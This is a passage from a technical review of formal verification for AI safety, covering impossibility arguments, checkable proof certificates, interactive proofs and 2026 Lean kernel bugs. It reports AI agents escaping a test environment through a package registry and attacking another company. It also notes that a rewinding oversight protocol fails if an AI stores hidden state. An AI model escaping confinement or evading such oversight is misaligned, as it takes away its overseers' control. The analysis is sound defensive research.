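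The third theorem, Boris Trakhtenbrot's, is meant to answer the objection that real computers are finite. It concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations among them, such as memory cells and their neighbours. No algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. To prove this, one writes a statement for each machine that describes a complete run ending in a halt. The statement is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. A list of everything true in all finite structures would therefore identify all the machines that never halt, which no algorithm can do.

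Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify a safety property across all finite hardware configurations, but the theorem only rules out a method that works for every statement. Many individual statements about all finite structures, such as "every non-empty finite ordering has a largest element", have short proofs. For a single finite structure, he objects that an exhaustive search may be hopelessly long, as in chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions. This is a fair objection to exhaustive search, but a proof need not check every position. For example, we can prove that a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one without going through the positions one by one.

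He also overstates how long it takes to check finite systems. He asserts that some specifications have no "sub-exponential" verification procedure, assuming P ≠ PSPACE (that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory are not solvable in polynomial time). But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Such results also describe how the time grows across an infinite family of cases, so they don't give the time needed to check any one system.

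He makes a more serious error in applying his theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a self-modification preserves its safety status. He infers that no algorithm can decide, for programs *already known to be safe*, whether the next version will be safe. The paper's own example refutes this. There, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the modification produces a program that answers on no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The difficulty was in deciding whether the *original* program was safe, which the inference takes as known.

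The inferred statement does hold for some other modifications. Suppose "safe" means answering on input 0, and the new program does on each input what the old one did on the next input. The new program is then safe exactly when the old one answers on input 1, and knowing that the old one answers on 0 gives no general way to tell whether it does. But this again rules out only a method that works for all programs.

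### An argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a version of Gödel's theorem due to Gregory Chaitin. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan lets $x$ record one interaction (an input, the AI system's output and a policy) and writes $P(x)$ for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem is that for every theory $T$ that proves only truths and is able to express these statements, once $n$ is large enough, $T$ proves no statement of the form

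$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

for any $x$. The proof is short and correct. Suppose $T$ proved such statements for arbitrarily large $n$. One could write a program that goes through all proofs in $T$, stops at the first one of a statement of this form, and outputs the $x$ in it. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits when $n$ is a million. So a very short program outputs $x$, although $T$ has proved that no short program does.

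Hasan concludes that no theory can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the theorem is about proving both that an interaction $x$ complies and that $K(x)>n$, and the difficulty lies entirely in proving that $K(x)>n$. A policy that permits everything is a counterexample, since $T$ can prove in one line that any interaction complies with it, however complex the interaction is.

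The payment gate gives a less trivial counterexample. Given a log of a million random requests and the gate's decisions, one can prove that the log respects the limit by adding up the approved payments. $T$ can prove this sum, though it may be unable to prove that the log is complex. The same holds for every policy that a mechanical test can check, since a theory containing Robinson arithmetic proves all true instances of such a test. The conclusion is therefore false for the policies that a verifier would most naturally enforce.

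Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each interaction. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Hasan defines certifying an interaction as having a proof in $T$ that it complies, so if some interactions had no such proof, nobody could attach one to them.

Hasan credits the idea to *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which applies Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem to guardrails on AI systems. The paper defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones, so the guardrails must classify every prompt correctly. This requirement would be much easier to meet if the guardrails were allowed to refuse harmless requests.

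### Four conditions for a safety proof

Kang and Kim also ask whether a good enough AI could overcome undecidability by guessing well. They consider a loop in which an AI proposes candidates, such as exploits for a program or proofs of a statement, and a checker tests each one. The loop returns "yes" when a candidate passes and "no" when it gives up. They prove that if the underlying question is undecidable, the loop wrongly returns "no" in infinitely many cases, for every computable proposer and every computable rule for giving up. If there were only finitely many mistakes, a table could correct them, and the corrected loop would decide the undecidable question.

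If the checker is correct, the loop is right whenever it answers "yes." An AI's failure to find an exploit therefore doesn't show that a program is safe, nor does its failure to find a safety proof show that the program is unsafe. But if the AI finds a safety proof for one specific program, the theorem gives no reason to doubt that proof.

They then list four conditions for an accepted proof to guarantee that a deployed system is safe. Three are familiar: the verifier is sound (it accepts only derivations in $T$), $T$ is consistent, and the formal specification expresses what people mean by safety. The fourth is that the "schema" is adequate. The schema specifies which real channels count as inputs to the program and which real events count as violations. It must cover anything that could make the deployed system differ from the program in the proof, including a faulty compiler or processor.

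Their example of a bad schema is the incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents got out through a package registry, a service for downloading software. The tests of the environment had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

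Their suggestion of proving the kernel correct "in a further theory" needs correcting, because $T$ itself can often prove the kernel sound, as they define soundness. They write as if the kernel raised the same problem as consistency, but the consistency of $T$ is the only one of the four conditions that Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent $T$ from proving.

### Broader claims of impossibility

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove a larger conclusion from Gödel's theorems and the halting problem, that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. It proposes letting AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. Its formal result is that the controllability of AI agents is undecidable. This would show that no general method can tell which agents are controllable, but many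 could still be controllable. The paper's experiments, in which language models debated ethical questions, concern how easily models change their stated opinions and do not bear on the mathematical claim.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* compares Gödel's unprovable sentences to the command "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. The comparison fails because Gödel's sentence $G$ involves no contradiction. It is a true statement about numbers that has no proof in $F$. The command shows only that some sentences are useless as commands, and an operator can avoid giving them.

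Großmann (2026) argues more carefully in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. The paper collects results showing that verification is undecidable for general programs and computationally hard even for simple properties of neural networks. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. But Großmann is arguing against the possibility of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions, and the results do count against that.

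### Designing the system around the proof

The standard reply to all these results is to build a system with a proof that it has the desired property, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting from components that provably have the property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to have the property.

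They also recommend requiring every AI system to halt, arguing that its other properties then become decidable. This is true if the number of possible inputs is finite. A network that takes $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible inputs, and one could in principle try them all. It is false if the number is infinite. For example, a program that checks whether a given even number satisfies Goldbach's conjecture halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs "no" would settle the conjecture.

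Their more practical proposal avoids the question by having a judge program examine each output of the AI system and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. If the judge and the model always halt, every output that leaves the system has the judge's approval, and nobody has to analyse the model. The payment gate works in much the same way.

The reply has drawbacks. Melo and colleagues mention the extra running time, the loss of accuracy when the default replaces a useful answer, and above all the difficulty of writing the judge. Their guarantee also weakens when the model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, because the loop may never end and the judge may never receive a final output. They would cap the number of steps, which cuts off some long tasks that would have succeeded. Gumbau Mezquita describes similar tradeoffs. A monitor restricted to a simple formal language cannot permit actions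 whose safety can't be expressed in that language, and a planner limited to a few steps ahead is easier to check but cannot account for long-term consequences.

As Pérez-Acle's self-checking program shows, some safe systems will also remain unprovable in any given theory. Panigrahy (2018), in *Can we know the Whole Truth?*, shows how to construct one for the property of halting on every input. The program takes as input a proof and a second program. If a given verifier accepts the proof that the second program always halts, the first program runs the second on this same input and returns the opposite answer. If the verifier is correct, the first program always halts, but the verifier never accepts it because it differs from every program the verifier accepts. Anyone who trusts the verifier can therefore conclude that the first program always halts and add it to the approved list. The same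 construction then produces another such program for the extended verifier, and for every later extension.

Designers are unlikely to write such programs by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes standard set theory as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, and software verification proofs rarely need close to its full strength. If people can't prove that a useful AI system behaves correctly, the more likely reason is that nobody can specify what it should do or find an invariant in its behaviour. A spending limit has a one-line specification and an obvious invariant, but "give the customer good advice" has neither, and using a stronger theory would not provide them.

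## Asking for a certificate that a weaker program can check

A company could prove its payment gate's limit in an afternoon. For a larger system, it would probably have to accept a proof from a supplier or an AI without knowing how careful or honest the author was. To avoid relying on the author, it can ask for a certificate, a record of the proof complete enough for a separate program to check. If the checker is correct and accepts the certificate, the theorem has a proof, whoever or whatever found it.

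The checker can be far weaker than whatever produced the certificate. A person can check a completed Sudoku in a minute, though solving it may take an hour. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and checking time grow at most polynomially with the size of the question. Safety claims are harder to certify because they have the form "no input breaks the specification", which no single example can prove.

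### Refuting four clauses

SAT solvers, which engineers use to find faults in hardware and software, are a simple example. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are each true or false and searches for values that make the whole formula true. The engineer writes a formula that describes a fault, so any solution is an example of the fault. If there is no solution, the design does not have that fault.

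Suppose the payment gate stored its total in eight bits, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. The formula would describe a step in which the gate approves a request that takes the true total above 200. A solver would find a solution, such as a total of 200 and a request for 100. The sum of 300 wraps round to 44, so the gate approves the payment. If the gate had enough bits to prevent this, the solver would report "unsatisfiable", meaning that no solution exists.

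Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that anyone can check a solution, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" alone leaves nothing to inspect, so the solver should also supply a refutation. Philipp's example is a formula with four clauses, each of which joins literals (variables or their negations) with "or".

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The checker uses a rule called unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. To check a new clause, the checker assumes the clause is false and propagates until every literal in some existing clause is false. This contradiction shows that the new clause follows from the existing ones. Each line of the certificate contains a new clause and a hint, which lists, in order, the clauses to use.

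| Line | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assumes x is false. Clause 1 makes y true. Clause 2 is then false, so x must be true. |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes x true. Clause 3 makes y true. Clause 4 is then false. |

The empty clause has no literals, so nothing can make it true, and a formula that implies it has no solution. The checker does no searching. If the hint in line 5 were "1, 3", clause 1 would still make y true, but clause 3 would also be true. The checker would find no contradiction and reject the certificate.

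### DRAT and LRAT

Most solvers write refutations in the DRAT format, which lists the new clauses without hints. The checker has to find the relevant clauses itself and may need thousands of propagations to check one line. DRAT files also contain deletions, which save memory and need no checking, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

DRAT also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula. For example, the formula "x or y" does not imply x, since y alone could be true. But adding the clause x is harmless, because any solution remains a solution if we set x to true.

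In general, a line may add a clause $C$ containing a literal $l$ if, for every existing clause $D$ that contains the opposite of $l$, unit propagation shows that $C$ or the rest of $D$ must be true. Suppose that a solution of the old formula makes $C$ false. Switching $l$ to true makes $C$ true, and it could make false only clauses that contain the opposite of $l$. The rest of each such clause was already true, because $C$ was false. The addition is therefore safe, since the enlarged formula still has a solution.

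Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced LRAT, which adds the hints. In their setup, a solver writes a DRAT file, a fast program called drat-trim converts it to LRAT, and a verified checker reads the result. They built one checker in Coq and another in the theorem prover ACL2. The Coq theorem states that, for every list of hints, if the checker accepts, the formula is unsatisfiable. A bug in the solver or the converter may therefore produce a file that the checker rejects, but it cannot make the checker accept a false claim, so neither program has to be trusted.

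This precaution is worthwhile. Philipp reports soundness bugs in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, and in five solvers, including the widely used z3.

Checking also takes less time and storage than it used to. The solver CaDiCaL can now write LRAT directly, and *Happy Ending* (2024) describes sending its output straight to a verified checker while the solver is still running, so nobody has to store the proof. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking CaDiCaL's LRAT proofs now takes less time than finding them.

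### The 200-terabyte proof

Yampolskiy lists very long proofs among the obstacles to verification and gives a 200-terabyte proof as the record. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) produced it in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* to answer a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$. They showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

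A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but proving the impossibility required a refutation. Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable for the group it is in, and gave each triple two clauses that prevent all three of its numbers from being in the same group. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about 35,000 processor-hours. Checking the proof took about 16,000 more processor-hours. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the full proof.

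Their checker was not formally verified, but *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check with one that was. The proof was regenerated for this check and filled 389 terabytes with hints included. The verified checker accepted all million cases, using at most 67 megabytes of memory. So the proof could be verified even though it was too long for a person to read.

The second check took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as finding the proof, so checking is not always faster than finding. The checker's advantage over the solver was that its job was much simpler, so people could prove the checker correct.

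Neither checker tests whether the clauses express the original question correctly, but Heule and colleagues' program for generating the clauses is 19 lines long, so a reader can check it by hand.

### Code that carries its proof

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied certificates to programs from untrusted suppliers. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory.
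2. The supplier sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software goes through the program's instructions and computes a formula, called the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the supplied proof is a proof of this formula. The recipient can then run the program without monitoring it for violations of the policy.

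For an approved request to the payment gate, the verification condition is

$$T \le 200 \;\wedge\; T + r \le 200 \;\rightarrow\; T + r \le 200$$

which is trivially true. Now suppose an attacker changes the limit in the program from 200 to 300 and leaves the proof alone. The recipient computes the condition from the altered program, so the second 200 becomes 300. The new condition is false for $T=200$ and $r=100$, and no correct checker will accept a proof of it. If the attacker alters the program in some way that leaves the condition provable, the altered program still obeys the policy.

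The software that computes the verification condition is part of the trusted base and can be large. Andrew Appel's foundational proof-carrying code, introduced in 2001, removes this software from the trusted base. The recipient specifies only the axioms of logic, what each machine instruction does, and the policy. The supplier must prove from these alone that the program obeys the policy. In 2003, Appel and colleagues reported a trusted base of fewer than 2,700 lines. The supplier's job becomes harder, because the proof must now justify reasoning that the recipient's software used to do.

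### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof-carrying code to any machine that a dangerous AI could use, such as graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesisers. Secure hardware would refuse to run any program without a valid safety proof. AI systems would write the programs and find the proofs, which simple checkers would verify. The programs would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily.

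They argue that even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem. This is right if the theory is consistent and the checker is correct, and it is a good reason to prefer a proof to an AI's assurance that a program is safe.

The proposal divides the work into four tasks: discovering algorithms, writing specifications, writing code that meets them, and proving that it does. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered the last two the hard ones. AI has since made both much easier. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote 44,653 lines of definitions and proofs in Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for three verified checkers, and a person reviewed only the specifications.

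Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates the proposal, includes two objections from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove a realistic general AI safe, and suspects that such a proof would be possible only for an imaginary design needing infeasible amounts of computation. He adds that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. The first objection has less force against Tegmark and Omohundro, because their checkers would examine the programs that an AI writes rather than the AI itself. The second applies to any proof about the physical world.

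Writing the specifications is a more serious problem. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design systems to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", but nobody has formally defined what makes a molecule safe for humans. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that met this specification would still admit a thief with a stolen password.

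Their plan also requires every maker of powerful hardware to take part, and a proof cannot ensure that they do. They also go too far in claiming that malicious AIs will very likely find a weakness in any system without a safety proof. Pérez-Acle's self-checking program is safe but has no safety proof under its own rules.

### Checking by random questions

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can check but cannot question. A checker that can ask random questions can verify some claims for which no short certificate is known.

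For example, suppose a powerful program, the prover, has to show that two networks differ in more than the labels on their nodes. The checker, or verifier, secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and sends it to the prover, which has to identify the network it came from. The verifier repeats this 20 times. A strong enough prover will always be right if the networks differ, but otherwise it can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million.

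The sum-check protocol does something similar for sums with a huge number of terms. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) uses it to check the calculations of a language model. A small example is the polynomial

$$g(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$$

with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The prover claims that the values of $g$ add up to 4 when each variable runs over 0 and 1. This is true, since the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3.

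1. The prover sends $g_1(X) = g(X,0)+g(X,1) = 4X$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1) = 0+4 = 4$. It then picks a random number, here 5, and computes $g_1(5)=20$.
2. The prover must now show that $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=20$. It sends $g_2(X)=g(5,X)=5+10X$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=5+15=20$, picks another random number, here 7, and computes $g_2(7)=75$.
3. The verifier computes $g(5,7)=5+2\cdot5\cdot7=75$ for itself. The values agree, so it accepts.

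Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 10. It could not send $4X$, which gives a sum of 4, so it would need another expression of the form $a+bX$, such as $10X$, because the verifier rejects higher powers of $X$. Two different expressions of this form agree for at most one of the 101 possible values of $X$. At 5, $10X$ gives 50, but the true value is 20.

The prover must then defend the false claim that $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=50$. It might send $5+40X$, which passes the next check because $5+45=50$. At 7 this gives 285, which is 83 modulo 101, while the verifier's own calculation gives 75. A false claim passes only if the prover's polynomial agrees with the true one at one of the two random numbers, so its chance is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

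If $g$ has $v$ variables, each raised to at most the power $d$, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime $p$, the chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most $vd/p$, which is negligible when $p$ is large. The sum has $2^v$ terms, but the verifier needs only $v$ rounds and one evaluation of $g$.

The same method can show that a formula has no solutions. Each clause becomes a polynomial that is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. For example, "x or y" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. Multiplying these polynomials and summing the product over all assignments gives the number of solutions, and the prover has to show that this sum is 0. The modulus must be larger than the number of possible assignments, so that a positive count cannot appear as 0. The exchange stays short even if every known refutation of the formula is enormous.

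Adi Shamir proved a much more general result in 1992, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) states as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The prover may need exponential time in general, so the theorem does not make its work feasible.

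The verifier's random numbers must be unpredictable. A prover that knew the first one would be 5 could falsely claim a sum of 10 and send $37+37X$. This passes the first check, because $37+74=111$, which is 10 modulo 101. At $X=5$ the polynomial equals 222, which is 20 modulo 101. That is the true value, so the prover can answer honestly from then on. A transcript of the exchange is therefore weak evidence for anyone who did not choose the random numbers. Practical systems avoid this problem by computing each number from everything sent before it, usually with a cryptographic hash function.

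### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was right. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6 and a proof is the equation $6 = 18 - 12$. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

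The best self-proving model gave the correct answer for 98.6% of test inputs and a valid proof for 96.0%. An ordinary model was right 99.8% of the time but gave no proofs, so its user could not tell which answers were wrong. With the self-proving model, the verifier rejects every wrong answer, so the user knows which answers still need checking. However, each task required its own model and verifier.

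General-purpose models can also act as provers. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested AI agents on 100 tasks that required a certificate or an exchange with a verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded on an average of 62. In eight cases among the 40 tasks with several rounds, it found the right method but still failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in following the protocol. Such failures leave the user without an answer but don't make the user accept a false one.

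The guarantee disappears if the verifier is a trained model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train one language model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Earlier training of this kind made answers less accurate. Kim and Lee avoid this by having a separate model rewrite finished solutions in a checkable form. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after. They also prove that no wrong solution can fool the verifier once training reaches an ideal equilibrium, but real training only approximates one. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model may miss a flawed argument on subjects near the limit of its competence. The regress of verifiers is a practical concern here because the checker is nearly as hard to examine as the prover.

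### Human judgment, long certificates and P versus NP

All these methods need a claim with an exact mathematical meaning. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers checking a long contract in which human judgment determines whether each passage is correct. IP = PSPACE does not cover such cases, because its proof relies on access to the computation's internal workings. If the result depends on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all.

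Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can do better if a small fraction of wrong judgments cannot change the result. Suppose the result stays the same unless more than 5% of the judgments are wrong. Then more than 5% of the judgments behind any false result must be wrong, and 90 random checks would miss all of the wrong ones less than 1% of the time. The verifier must also check that the prover combined the judgments correctly, which the rest of the protocol does.

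*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by resetting the AI to a saved state before each question, so that its answers cannot depend on the other questions. In the paper's experiment, the verifier consulted the judge (an image classifier standing in for a person) about 76 times, even for a computation that consulted it 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere the reset does not erase.

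Certificates may also be too long to check. Most complexity theorists expect that no format provides a polynomial-length certificate for every unsatisfiable formula, but the question is open. Heule and colleagues raise the possibility that their theorem has no proof much simpler than their huge division into cases. The situation is worse in Peano arithmetic, where no computable function of a provable statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, an algorithm could decide which statements are provable by trying every proof up to that length, and no algorithm can decide this.

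Finally, nobody has proved that finding certificates is fundamentally harder than checking them. Whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols is a question in NP, since the proof is the certificate. If P = NP, an algorithm could find such a proof in time polynomial in $n$. P versus NP is still open, but the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a proof checked in Lean refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic version of the SAT problem takes exponential time. He also reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

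An accepted LRAT certificate would remain valid even if P = NP, because its correctness does not depend on how hard it was to find. By contrast, the very short proofs of long computations that blockchains use rely on the assumption that a cheating prover cannot solve certain cryptographic problems in a reasonable time. Anyone who accepts such a proof must add that assumption to the trusted base.

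## Choosing a small kernel and running independent checkers

An LRAT checker applies a few simple rules, but proofs about ordinary software usually need a much richer logic, so a proof assistant's kernel is a more complicated program with more room for mistakes. Someone worried about a faulty kernel can choose a proof assistant whose kernel is short enough to read, or check the same proof with a second, separately written program, called an independent checker. The second option is easier with some proof assistants than others, because they differ in what they keep after accepting a proof.

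### Two designs

In the 1970s, Robin Milner built a proof assistant called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls that Milner designed the programming language ML for this kind of work. ML has abstract types, which are kinds of data that only certain functions can create. In LCF, "theorem" is an abstract type, and the functions that create theorems are the rules of inference, which make up the kernel. The rest of the program can store and combine theorems, but it can only get a new one by calling the kernel. HOL Light and Isabelle follow this design.

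Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, begun in the late 1960s, stored each proof in full as data. The requirement that a small, separate program be able to check such a proof is now called the de Bruijn criterion. Lean and Rocq also store proofs this way, as expressions called proof terms.

The payment gate's proof includes an inference that shows the difference. Suppose someone has already proved two statements:

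- (1) If the gate approves the first request, then the new total is at most 200.
- (2) The gate approves the first request.

In an LCF-style system, (1) and (2) are values of type "theorem". The user's program passes both to the kernel function for this rule, which tests whether (1) has the form "if A then B" and whether (2) is exactly A. If so, the function returns a new theorem, B (the new total is at most 200). If not, it reports an error and creates no theorem. The system normally keeps no record of how it obtained a theorem.

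In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function $f$ that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If $a$ is a proof of A, then the expression $f\,a$, meaning $f$ applied to $a$, is a proof of B. The kernel treats statements as types and checks the expression much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a word:

$$f : A \rightarrow B, \quad a : A \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f\,a : B$$

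If $a$ proved some other statement, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the expression. The expression $f\,a$ stays on disk afterwards, so any other program that implements the rules can check it again.

The two kernels apply the same rule but take proofs in different forms. An LCF-style proof is usually a script, a program that calls the kernel's functions, so checking it means running the supplier's program alongside the kernel. ML's type system stops ordinary code from forging a theorem. But HOL Light is written in OCaml, a descendant of ML with some functions that bypass the type system, and a malicious script could use them. A proof term is only data, so a checker can read it without running any of the supplier's code.

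### What the kernels contain

HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels in serious use. Its author, John Harrison, estimates the kernel's length at about 400 lines of OCaml. The kernel contains ten rules of inference, such as chaining two equations or substituting for a variable, and the system adds three axioms. Everything else, including the natural numbers, lists and recursive functions, comes from definitions and proofs outside the kernel.

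A checker for Lean is several times as long. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, a personal blog post, describes one written in Rust with over 1,000 lines in its core and over 5,000 including imported modules. Some of this code handles basic parts of the language, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists as names, expressions and "universe levels" (ranks that prevent a type from containing itself). Much of the difficulty comes from two other jobs.

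Inductive types are one source of complexity in Lean's kernel. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Lean's kernel generates the type's induction principle from this list, whereas HOL Light derives it by proof. The hardest cases are nested types, in which the new type appears inside another one, such as a folder that contains a list of folders. The kernel translates nested definitions into simpler ones, which takes a lot of bookkeeping.

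The other job is deciding whether two expressions are equal by computing them, as with 2 + 2 and 4. This shortens many proofs, but the kernel then has to run programs quickly to check them.

Paulson traces the difference to a preference among logicians for assuming as little as possible. Recursion and data types derived from a few axioms cannot introduce a contradiction, while each feature built into the kernel might. The bugs discovered in 2026 mostly support this.

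### The bugs of 2026

Large kernels had had serious bugs before. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

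Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not check the types of certain arguments in nested inductive types, because its translation dropped them before the check. Nanoda did check those arguments, but it failed to verify the name of the structure's type in expressions that pick out one component of a structure. The false proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in an argument that the official kernel did not check. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true, and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

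Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel.

More bugs followed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, then reported further problems that OpenAI's internal models had found. The table lists the best-documented cases, based on de Moura's account and The Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

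| Release with the fix | What the official kernel failed to check properly | Nanoda's verdict on the false proof | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | That an "opaque" definition contains no undefined variables | Not reported | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 28 July | The types of some arguments in nested inductive types | Old version accepted it because of a separate bug | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance |
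| 10 August | Whether a type might turn out to be a proposition | Rejected | OpenAI |
| 21 August | Whether two expressions are equal (the answer could depend on earlier queries) | Rejected | OpenAI |
| 21 August | Whether an expression is a proposition, in cases where its type could not be simplified | Accepted | OpenAI |

The release of 10 August fixed two other soundness bugs, in the module system and in the naming of nested types, which brings the total to seven in a month. An eighth way to prove "False" used Lean's runtime instead of its kernel. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August.

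The Collatz bug was more dangerous than the one fixed on 22 July, because it survived when the proof was exported and checked in a separate process. An attacker could use the July bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) adds that the three problems OpenAI reported in August, including the one in the runtime, all required deliberately constructed input. These problems matter to anyone who receives proofs from a stranger or an AI, but hardly to people who write their own proofs in the normal way.

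The total reflects how hard people searched more than how bad Lean is. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few such bugs in Lean for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them. A proof assistant with a cleaner record may likewise have few known bugs only because few people have attacked it.

### Are stored proofs worth keeping?

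Paulson published his essay five days after the Collatz disproof appeared. He created Isabelle, so neither he nor de Moura is neutral, though he admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He argues that stored proofs take up a lot of memory and have been unnecessary since LCF, half a century ago. He also knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that won't start when the first car breaks down.

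The bugs that OpenAI found show that a second checker can stop a proof that the official kernel accepts. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all the mistakes in the first batch, and according to the release notes, it caught two exploits of the equality bug. But people searching for bugs had already found those errors, so these cases do not show that anyone discovered a bug by running a second checker, which may be what Paulson meant by "detected".

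Someone deciding whether to rely on a proof needs the checker to reject a false one, even if it makes no discoveries. By that standard, nanoda would have helped with most of the bugs in the table and failed with at least one. The Collatz case is evidence both for and against using a second checker. The second checker failed, but only because its user had an old copy, and getting past both checkers took two separate bugs.

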